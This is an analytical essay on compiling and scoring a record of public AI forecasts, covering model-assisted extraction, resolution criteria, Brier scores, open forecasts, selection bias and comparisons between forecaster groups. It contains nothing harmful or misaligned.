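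Luu gives a much fuller account of how a language model was used. For the record of Zitron's forecasts, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, with no preference for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu thought ChatGPT had misread some of the posts, generally in ways that would have made Zitron wrong. Errors like these lower the forecaster's score and don't cancel out over a large number of rows, so an audit should record whether each error raises or lowers the score.

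Before publishing, Luu had ChatGPT and Claude check the article. They found some minor errors, though ChatGPT also objected to things that weren't errors, such as tongue-in-cheek remarks. Claude found nothing that ChatGPT missed. A reader later noticed that a forecast Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, which both models had evidently missed. Luu admits getting sloppy after reading many bad arguments in a row, and thinks that doing the job well would take someone with unusual endurance or a team rating independently. Human checkers also get tired, so short sessions are better than one long one.

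Two more ambitious plans would collect forecasts automatically. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* proposes a website that would search the web for them, but its proposer found it too difficult to build in one sitting with Anthropic's coding tool. The commenter on jessicata's list who suggested collecting influencers' predictions also suggested a more modest version that would collect only tweets predicting benchmark scores. Those forecasts include a named test and a number, so a model is less likely to misread them and a person can check them quickly.

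Accurate extraction doesn't make up for a poor choice of forecasters. When Spicer asked forum readers for suggestions in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one reader said they could name Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, but only because they disagreed with him and expected him to look bad. The reader wanted Spicer to choose more or less at random from people who aren't famous for their predictions, and would not cite a cherry-picked result to a policymaker.

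### Dividing the work

A workable arrangement uses the model to search, an ordinary program to check the wording, and a person to check everything else.

The model reads one saved source at a time and proposes rows for the suggestions sheet. Each row has to include an exact quotation and its location. The model can also suggest a speaker, dates and coded values, but coded_by has to contain the model's name and version until a person has approved them. This lets the compiler find the rows to redo if a later model is better.

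The program searches the saved source for each quotation. It should first convert both texts to the same style of quotation marks, dashes and spaces, and search separately for the pieces on either side of an ellipsis. A quotation that isn't found never goes into the sheet automatically, which keeps out sentences the model invented. Some mismatches will be harmless. For example, Taylor's version of Dario Amodei's forecast has "3 to 6 months", while the transcript spells out the numbers. But a person who opened the transcript to find the mismatch would also notice that Taylor's version leaves out "I think".

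Matching a quotation to the saved text confirms only that the words appear there, not who said them, whether the speaker then retracted them, or whether the transcript is accurate. A person therefore reads the surrounding passage and confirms the speaker, the statement date and the meaning, listening to the recording if there is one. If a second model does this check instead, its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately, because two models can misread a passage in the same way.

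To measure recall, someone also has to read a few complete sources without seeing the model's suggestions. Suppose this person finds 20 forecasts in five podcast episodes, and the model found 13 of them. Recall is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 82%. The compiler should publish this figure beside the error rate. Otherwise, users may assume that the number of forecasts listed for a guest is the number the guest made.

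## Judging outcomes and measuring calibration

A sheet that passes all these checks still contains only forecasts. Someone later has to decide whether each one came true and record the verdict, with its evidence, as the forecast's resolution.

### What a resolution needs

The compiler should write the criteria for judging a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, to prevent disputes like the one over Amodei's code forecast. Harvested statements rarely include such criteria, so the compiler has to write them from the quotation on the day of the entry. If the deadline has already passed, the compiler can still write them before looking for evidence.

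These columns go at the end of the forecasts sheet. The sample shows how a careful compiler might have recorded Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still open at the time.

| Column | Codebook line | Sample |
|---|---|---|
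| criteria | What would make the forecast true | An OpenAI reasoning model produces a correct solution to an open Millennium Prize problem by 31 December 2025 |
| criteria_date | Day someone wrote the criteria | 2025-01-02 |
| verdict | true, false, partial, unclear or open | false |
| event_date | Day the event happened, even if late; blank if it hasn't | 2026-09-08 |
| evidence_link | Stored copy of the best evidence | address of the copy |
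| judge | Name of whoever decided | AB |
| judged_on | Day of the verdict | 2026-01-05 |
| reason | One sentence | No solution by the deadline |

Using a fixed set of verdicts makes the results countable. In jessicata's 2025 list, nine of the eleven graded forecasts about that year failed, but those nine have five different labels: "False", "False, but close", "Mostly false", "Likely false" and "False in the relevant sense". The distinctions are useful, since "Likely false" means the evidence is uncertain and "False, but close" means the forecast nearly came true. They belong in the reason column, so that all nine forecasts can have the same verdict.

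"Unclear" has to be on the list because sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,499 questions about current events and resolve them a few months later. An expert forecaster rechecked 100 of the verdicts and found four errors. The expert thought three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, for example because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and the models had identified only one of these. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro gave the first verdicts, which on their own would have marked none of the 1,499 questions as unanswerable. The models tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. A compiler who uses a model as a judge should therefore check the rows with little evidence most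 carefully.

The criteria also need to specify any starting figure. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the annualised revenue of leading AI companies would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that a friend put the starting figure at about $6.4 billion. She thinks she made her forecast by multiplying the starting figure she was given. If so, she would have forecast about $24 billion from the higher figure, and her error would have been less than half as large.

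### Partial credit in the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report's record of 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses gives a hit rate of 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit, and 67% if they count as full hits. The choice of scoring rule matters even more in a small batch. The ten forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits and five partials, so their hit rate is 20%, 45% or 70% under the same three rules.

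The team scores a forecast as a partial when it had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right trend through the wrong company. It doesn't always follow this definition. One 2021 forecast was that small models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. According to State of AI Report's own note, Google's MaxViT "almost matched" the record, with 89.53% against 90.88%. It had about a fifth of the parameters, 475 million against 2.44 billion. MaxViT missed both conditions, but the team counted the forecast as a hit. The team scored its forecast about Apple's on-device AI as a miss, even though it describes that forecast as the cleanest example of choosing the right trend and the wrong protagonist, which fits the definition of a partial.

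Two other verdicts have problems with wording and timing. The team scored a 2023 forecast as a hit using the wording that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of chips for running AI models, and admits in a note that the 2024 edition had broadened the forecast to this wording. The team also gave a partial to the forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the US elections of November 2026. That verdict should have been "open", because the report came out on 8 October, before the elections.

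Readers can find all of this in the team's published file. The overall percentage is harder to interpret. The team argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". But several of its correct forecasts were that nothing unusual would happen, including that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position and that global AI governance would hardly get beyond voluntary commitments. Without a probability for each forecast, readers can't tell how much credit a correct one deserves.

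The latest set ends with a forecast that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." In a Korean commentary, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that the team promises to grade forecasts on all their conditions, not just the easiest one, but this forecast has none. Lee contrasts this with the expert panel LEAP, which defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a human. The team could still fix this by publishing a definition before the year ends.

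### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it describes a path, and events can follow that path more slowly than predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore estimates a pace for each of 15 quantitative forecasts and lists every result in a public spreadsheet. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The summary figure was about 0.65.

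That figure depends on how the group averaged. The plain average is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. Seven of the 15 forecasts concern computing power, so that subject gets almost half the weight in the plain average. The group considers computing power less central to AI progress than that share suggests, so it preferred to average within each category first, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. The reason is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the group settled on the method before seeing the results. A compiler who plans to publish an average should therefore write down the method along with the criteria.

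It can also be unclear which forecast to grade. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the graph the group had shared, which contained an error. A record of public forecasts should use 0.66, because people saw the faulty curve, and mention 1.04 in the notes.

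In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group had by then dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and the late-2025 computing forecasts, and had split one estimate of how much AI speeds up research into two. The earlier figure of 0.65 therefore covers a different set of forecasts, though the rise may be real. The group's biggest error was about how prominent AI is in public opinion. It wondered whether its measure was poor, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier but the survey it used shows no change. It still reported the error, which was right because a new measure can only apply fairly to new forecasts.

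Some of the scenario's claims aren't numerical. One was that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. A footnote limited this claim to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly unprompted. The group didn't make clear how far this counts against the forecast.

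The independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario uses six labels. At one count in 2026, 14 predictions were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The maintainer adds the first three together to get 27 of 53, or 51%. However, only the 14 confirmed predictions have a final verdict, and no label means "false", so the tracker can show how closely events resemble the scenario but can't produce a hit rate. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the dated forecast failed, but the maintainer counts it as behind.

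### Forecasters as their own judges

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter of predictions for 2009. He later judged that 102 of 108 (94%) had come true, and in another count 127 of 147 (86%). In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers rated 172 predictions as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers whom Armstrong had recruited directly chose true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%.

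Some of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from counting. The three totals of 108, 147 and 172 show that he and Armstrong divided the text differently. One volunteer gave an example from the 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, and the volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The second is hardly a success, since it only states a limit on the predicted change. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because if three predictions depend on a fourth, one mistake is counted four times.

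Readers suggested that the volunteers might also have been less charitable than Kurzweil about vague wording, or less well informed about new technology. But two groups of outsiders, who disagreed with each other, both gave him scores far below his own figure, and counting alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. A sheet should therefore always name the judge and include at least one judge who isn't the forecaster.

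Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The plan in the call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), was to give each person all 105 statements in random order, so that the same predictions would not always come last, when people are tired. The 34 who replied made 3,078 judgements, about half of them a plain "false". The standard deviation of the judgements of each prediction averaged 0.97, whereas an even spread over all five ratings would give 1.4. The volunteers therefore agreed moderately, and a single judge could have produced a noticeably different score.

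They judged the predictions in 2020, but Armstrong had asked them to judge against the world as it was in 2019. The choice of year mattered for the predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. A reader noted that the pandemic had turned both from false to true within a few months.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 avoid several of these difficulties. In January she gave each a probability and a common deadline, the end of 31 December, and said she would rely on knowledgeable friends for tasks that were hard to test. She gave about 80% to five tasks and about 20% to five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her verdicts as of 13 August, which she reached with a lot of help from two AI models:

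| Subject | Task at 80% | Verdict | Task at 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not yet |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | not yet | Ten-minute film of festival quality | not yet |
| Game design | Decent two-hour visual novel | probably done | Excellent ten-hour text game | not yet |
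| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | done | Paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

The verdict is ambiguous because of the word "paper" in the forecast. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write a paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considers the forecast "beaten in spirit". As with Amodei's forecast, the original wording should decide the verdict.

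Her wording had also changed. In January the Slay the Spire task was to win as often as "a top player". In August it was to match a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is easier. The verdict is the same for both versions, but it might not have been. Judging forecasts by the wording in the sheet's quotation column prevents such changes from affecting the verdict.

### The Brier score

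For forecasts with probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three entries show how the formula works. The third is from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-type problem by December 2027.

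| Forecast | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLau: OpenAI model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Cotra: AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Todd: AI solves a problem of that kind by December 2027 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.86 |

The mean score is 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But it averages three entries by three different people, so it doesn't measure any one person's accuracy.

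Part of any score is luck. If events to which a forecaster gives probability p happen with frequency q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is uncertainty that nobody could have removed, and the second is the penalty for poor calibration. If 60% was the right probability for McLau's event, his expected score was 0.24, but he still had a 40% chance of getting 0.36.

How good a score is also depends on how often the events happened. Only about 29% of the events in Bosse and colleagues' questions did, and someone who knew this and answered 29% to every question would have scored about 0.21. Their best forecasting model scored 0.134, which is a smaller improvement over 0.21 than over 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

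Verdicts of "partial" don't fit the formula, because entering them as 0.5 would give a perfect score to anyone who had said 50%. It's better to split the forecast into parts with clear outcomes, or to leave it out and report how many rows were excluded. Ambiguous verdicts should be scored both ways, once as having happened and once as not. Suppose that by the end of the year all five of Cotra's easier tasks have happened and none of the harder ones have, except possibly the mathematics paper. Her score for the ten is then 0.04 if the paper doesn't count and 0.10 if it does.

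### The date an event happened

McLau's forecast failed on 31 December 2025. Just over eight months later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of its models that the equations of fluid motion can break down, which solved one of the six open problems. If a sheet records only whether the event has happened, anyone who updates it now will change "no" to "yes", and McLau's squared error will fall from 0.36 to 0.16, although his forecast hasn't changed. With an event_date column, a formula can compare the date with the deadline and keep the verdict at "no".

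An outcome can have several possible dates, so the person recording it has to choose one. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the AI agents reached their solution on 5 September and a computer check of the proof took another 17 hours. OpenAI published on 8 September. For most forecasts the publication date is the best choice, because it is the first on which outsiders could have known, but a forecast about what companies have *internally* would need the date of the solution. The codebook should specify which date applies. It also helps to link to a report by someone other than the company, such as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

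Similar forecasts about the same result can have different outcomes. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the institute that offers the prize poses the problem in four versions, and the model proved the two that amount to a disproof. OpenAI won't claim the prize money. A forecast that AI would *solve* a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 is therefore true. A forecast that AI would *win* a Millennium Prize by then has not come true so far, and a forecast that AI would prove that fluids always flow smoothly is false.

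### Statements without a probability

Most collected statements can't be used to test calibration because they don't include a probability. Of the eleven graded forecasts about 2025 in jessicata's list, only McLau's has one. Another includes the figure 75%, but that is the predicted AI score on a test called Humanity's Last Exam. None of the State of AI forecasts has a probability either.

A single date is no better. Someone who says "AGI in 2030" hasn't said how surprising 2028 or 2040 would be. If the dates really are medians, there is one thing to check, which is whether about half of the events happened before the date given. Otherwise, the compiler can calculate how many years the forecast was off. These three forecasts were all for events that have since happened:

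| Forecast | Year given | Year it happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 1980s: computer beats the chess champion | 1998 | 1997 | 1 year too late |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | about 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |

The Kurzweil date comes from a reader's comment under *Assessing Kurzweil*, and the last row is a survey median that Todd reports. If dates that were too early count as negative errors and dates that were too late as positive, the average error is minus a third of a year, which looks very accurate. Without the signs, the average is almost 20 years. A compiler should report both figures, because the first shows whether forecasts lean early or late and the second shows how far off they typically are.

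A forecast's error in years can be calculated only once the event has happened. Victor Taelin expected an AI as good as Taelin at proving theorems by the end of 2025, and Taylor marked this false. Until such an AI exists, the sheet can record only a minimum error, which grows every year. Leaving out rows like this would remove the most over-optimistic forecasts and make the rest look too cautious.

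### Forecasts that are still open

Imagine that in 2025 a hundred people each said that AGI would arrive by the end of a certain year, and that it eventually arrives in the middle of 2029:

| Deadline (end of year) | Number of forecasts | Verdict in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | false |
| 2027 | 20 | false |
| 2030 | 40 | true |
| 2040 | 30 | true |

In December 2026 only the first ten forecasts are due, and all of them are false, so the hit rate is 0%. At the start of 2028, 30 are due and the hit rate is still 0%. Then in 2029 the other 70 come true on the same day, and it jumps to 70%. The early figures cover only the people who gave the shortest deadlines, and they would be the same if AGI arrived in 2100. Counting the open forecasts as false doesn't help, because that also gives 0% today.

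Open forecasts can also bias the result upwards, because a forecast that something will happen by a deadline can succeed early but can't fail early. Suppose 100 such forecasts are due at the end of 2027 and 30 of the events have already happened. All 30 settled forecasts are then successes, even if none of the other 70 events happens by the deadline. The effect is reversed for people who gave an event a low probability. Todd's 7% forecast already has its terrible score because AI solved the problem early, but someone who was right to give 7% to an event with a December 2027 deadline won't get credit until then.

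The fair method is to choose a cut-off date and score every forecast with a deadline before it, including the dull ones, and none with a later deadline. The number of open forecasts should appear next to the result, and AI Forecast Ledger does this well. On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 forecasts, of which five were settled and one had come true, for a hit rate of 20%. It labelled the other six "not counted until settled". The final rate will be 64% if all six come true and 9% if none do, so the 20% is a poor guide to how the whole list will turn out.

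### Lists of failures

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is a timeline of 29 forecasts by 29 people, from 1950 to 2025. Each row cites an assessment, and a confidence grade separates clear failures from those with vague terms or disputed wording. All 29 forecasts failed, because the list includes only failures. Twelve of them were made in the last ten years, and the headline reports that in that period "12 of 29 named forecasters" set deadlines that passed unmet. This can be misread as a failure rate of 41%.

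The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out the successes. If the compilers looked at 40 forecasts to find these 29 failures, the failure rate was 73%. If they looked at 290, it was 10%. The list's recent failures cluster around self-driving cars, jobs, agents and AGI, but people may have been unusually bad at forecasting these subjects or may simply have made more forecasts about them. Keenable calls the list curated and "not an exhaustive census", which is accurate but easy to miss under that headline.

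Such a list can show how forecasts fail. Rodney Brooks, who expected the press to report the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, is the only one of the 12 who was too pessimistic. Calculating a failure rate would require going back to the sources and entering every forecast that had a deadline, whether right or wrong.

A milder form of selection affects every scorecard. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* notes that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so the results lean towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more. Cotra suspects a similar bias in her ten tasks, because she chose them partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. A compiler can at least report the number of rows marked "unclear" alongside the hit rate.

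### How many forecasts a calibration test needs

Suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to many events, but such events happen only 60% of the time. The number of resolved forecasts needed to detect this gap can be calculated from how much the results vary by chance.

If 70% is right, the share of events that happen in a set of n forecasts will vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), which is 0.458/√n. A test at the usual 5% significance level rejects the claim if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations away. The lower limit is therefore

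0.70 − 1.96 × 0.458/√n = 0.70 − 0.898/√n

If the true rate is 60%, the share will vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.490/√n. For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the error, the limit has to be 0.84 standard deviations above 0.60:

0.60 + 0.84 × 0.490/√n = 0.60 + 0.412/√n

Setting the two equal gives 0.10 = 1.310/√n, so √n is 13.1 and n is about 172. In a set of that size, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 120 events to happen and this one about 103, and the test would reject the claim at 108 or fewer. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the error:

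| Claimed | True rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 44 |
| 70% | 60% | 172 |
| 70% | 65% | 676 |

These forecasts are at or near 70%, so testing the same person's 20% and 90% forecasts requires separate sets of forecasts. Small sets provide almost no evidence of calibration. Cotra gave five tasks an 80% chance each. If four happen, the result matches her forecasts exactly, but if the true rate were 60%, at least four would still happen about a third of the time.

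The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent, which forecasts about AI seldom are. If 172 people each give 70% to AGI by the end of 2028, they will all be right or all be wrong, so the sheet will contain only one independent result. A standard correction covers less extreme cases. If forecasts come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then n forecasts count as only n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 172 forecasts count as about 31.

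Mistaken verdicts make the result even less reliable. The automatic judge that Bosse and colleagues tested was wrong about 5% of the time. If 5% of verdicts are reversed at random, events with a perfectly calibrated 70% forecast will appear to happen 68% of the time. That two-point error is a fifth of the gap the test is meant to detect. Careful checking by a person took them an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that speed, checking 172 verdicts would take about 37 hours.

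## Comparing forecasters, groups and periods

Few people will ever have 172 resolved forecasts near the same probability, but users can compare what people expect without waiting for outcomes. To compare fairly, they have to match the event, the statement date, the type of statement and how people came to be included, or allow for any differences.

A comparison in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) mixes different events, time horizons, forecast dates and kinds of forecaster. To show how widely estimates of AI risk vary, the institute cites Dario Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, then expert medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe in that survey round as the death of more than 10% of the world's population. Extinction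 would meet that definition, so on this wording Amodei should give the experts' event at least 25%. But the institute links to an article whose web address refers to "p doom", a loose term that can include disasters short of extinction, so a compiler should check his exact words. The experts' figures also stop at 2050, while the "next few decades" may not. Amodei's figure was taken from a statement from September 2025, while the experts answered a fixed question in mid-2026. He heads an AI company, while the institute recruited most of its experts from lists of prominent people. Amodei and the experts surely disagree, but because of these differences, the ratio of 25% to 2% doesn't measure by how much.

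The statement date can matter even within one survey. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, was still collecting answers to a survey about 2025 when OpenAI announced its o3 model. o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, from 2% to 24%, so people who answered later could base their forecasts on a more recent score. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks some forecasters both among all respondents and among those who answered before the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of all 413 forecasters, but 8th of the 138 who answered before it.

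### Surveys and public statements

AI Impacts suspects that people with exciting views speak up more. If so, public statements can give a very different median from a survey. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI in 2035 and the other 80 expect it in 2060. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second speak publicly, a compiler will find ten statements for 2035 and eight for 2060. The sheet's median will then be 2035, though a survey of all 100 would give 2060.

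AI Impacts compared the minPY, or earliest probable year, in seven surveys and in statements by similar people:

| Survey | Main participants | Median in similar people's statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
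| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

The three surveys of mixed groups are little help because their medians fall between those of the two groups, which is consistent with almost any theory.

The 23-year gap is the least reliable figure in the table. AI Impacts compared Bainbridge's respondents with people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, using 2062 as the latter group's median. The same page also gives this group a median of 2101 for statements since 2000, based on six people. The 2062 median may include three older statements. With 2101, the survey's median would be 16 years earlier than that of the statements, instead of 23 years later.

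Because Kruel's interviews are in both datasets, AI Impacts was partly comparing people with themselves, which tends to hide any difference. Only the AGI-09 comparison, which shows a seven-year gap, is between entirely separate groups. The results lean towards the selection argument, but AI Impacts' estimate of about a decade is little more than a guess. Sceptics can also have striking views, and if people at both extremes speak up, public statements will be more spread out than survey answers. Comparing medians won't reveal that difference.

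### Groups of 13 and 16 people

In statements made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median is 18 years earlier than the other AI researchers'. For almost any date this century, the share who expected AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among the AGI researchers. But with 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, 20 points is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The medians are also imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for the median of 13 people runs from the third-earliest answer to the third-latest. For the futurists and the "others", with six people each, the interval covers every answer.

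Kruel's interviews also show AGI researchers expecting AI sooner, with a median of 2031 against 2062 for the other group, though the interviews overlap with the statements. It's reasonable to think AGI researchers did expect AI sooner, but the samples can't support the estimate of an 18-year gap. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their forecasts earlier, which could account for part of the gap.

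Groups are easier to compare when everyone answers the same question, as in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences among the panel's computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy experts were small and rarely statistically significant. An earlier tournament by the same institute showed a clear difference between experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Different definitions can't explain this gap, but the same wave of models beat all three benchmarks, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

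Todd ranks more groups and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This ranking is less secure because the first three groups answered surveys, whereas someone had to choose which of the leaders' many public statements to count.

### Age and period

The Maes-Garreau law is the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If everyone forecast AI for their own 80th birthday, each extra year of age would shorten the horizon by a year, and the correlation between age and horizon would be −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017. With about 60 forecasts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.27 to 0.24, which rules out a strong tendency but not a weak one. A few very distant dates can also distort a correlation.

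The correlation between statement date and horizon was 0.13, so horizons hardly changed over time. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which makes them poor evidence about long-run trends. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also compares forecasts from before and after 2000. The shares of the two groups expecting AI within any given number of years differ by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

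All six forecasts from before 1980 have horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, the probability of this would be 1.6%. AI Impacts says it chose 2000 as a dividing line without conscious attention to the data, but doesn't say so for 1980. If it chose 1980 after noticing the cluster, the 1.6% figure overstates the evidence that early forecasts had shorter horizons.

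Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s. Their median forecast was 50 years, the third longest of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared. The figure is rough because respondents couldn't choose anything between 20 and 50 years, but it suggests that most researchers then were less optimistic than the six whose forecasts became famous. The apparent difference between periods may be mostly a difference between surveys and public statements.

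Failed forecasts are a misleading sample of the forecasts made in a period. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed forecasts had horizons similar to those of the whole MIRI dataset, and inferred that current forecasts were likely to be wrong in the same way. AI Impacts objects that forecasts with short horizons fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three with a horizon of 10 years, two of 20 and one of 30. The failed forecasts have an average horizon of under 17 years, although the average in every period is 20. The match that Armstrong and Sotala found is therefore evidence that later forecasters gave shorter horizons than earlier ones.

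### Asking new people or following the same ones

The large surveys of AI researchers question a new sample each time, which brings in people who have recently joined the field. Convergence Analysis lists their median dates for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT's arrival between the last two surveys is an obvious explanation for the 13-year drop, but a change of wording between surveys could also look like a change of opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that different framings of the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The apparent trend also depends on which survey comes first, since one from 2012–2013 had already given 2040.

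A change in who replies can also look like a change of opinion. Suppose five people expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, so the median is 2040. If the two with the latest dates don't reply next time, the median falls to 2035, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Following the same people avoids this problem. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by a point or less, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Surveying different people each time could have shown the small rise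 in the mean, but not how many people had changed their minds in each direction.

The drawback of a matched comparison is that it describes only the people who stayed. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

### Fifteen forecasters from 2023 to 2026

FutureSearch's chart follows the same fifteen forecasters over time, using forecasts they had already published. They include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the company heads Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other individuals are Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt, Nikola Jurkovic, Benjamin Todd, Peter Wildeford, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. The remaining two forecasters are the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself.

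The compiler of FutureSearch's chart thinks the people on it have the best track records, but gives no scores to show this. The chart also requires at least two precise forecasts from each person, which favours people who think AGI is close enough to be worth forecasting more than once. Convergence Analysis notes that prominent sceptics of short timelines have often declined to give dates of their own. A chart like this can't include sceptics who give no dates.

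The compiler acknowledges that the shared definition of AGI fits some of the fifteen forecasters' predictions only loosely, so it's safer to compare each person's forecast with their own earlier ones than to rank all fifteen by date. Even the comparison with earlier forecasts works only if the person kept the same definition.

The chart shows medians and approximate confidence intervals for about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, most forecasters moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Todd chose an earlier date. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026, including the compiler, moved their dates earlier.

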